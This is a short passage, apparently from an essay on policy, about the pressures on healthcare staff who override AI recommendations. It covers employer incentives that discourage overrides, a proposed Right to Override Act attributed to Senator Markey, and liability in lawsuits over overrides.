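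Employers can create the second incentive without a lawsuit, for example by asking staff to explain every override but not acceptances. Senator Markey's office lists among his bills a proposed Right to Override Act, which would require a human override in healthcare and protect staff who disagree with AI. The act could protect a nurse or radiologist from being punished by a manager, but in a lawsuit over an override, the jury would still learn that the software had been right.
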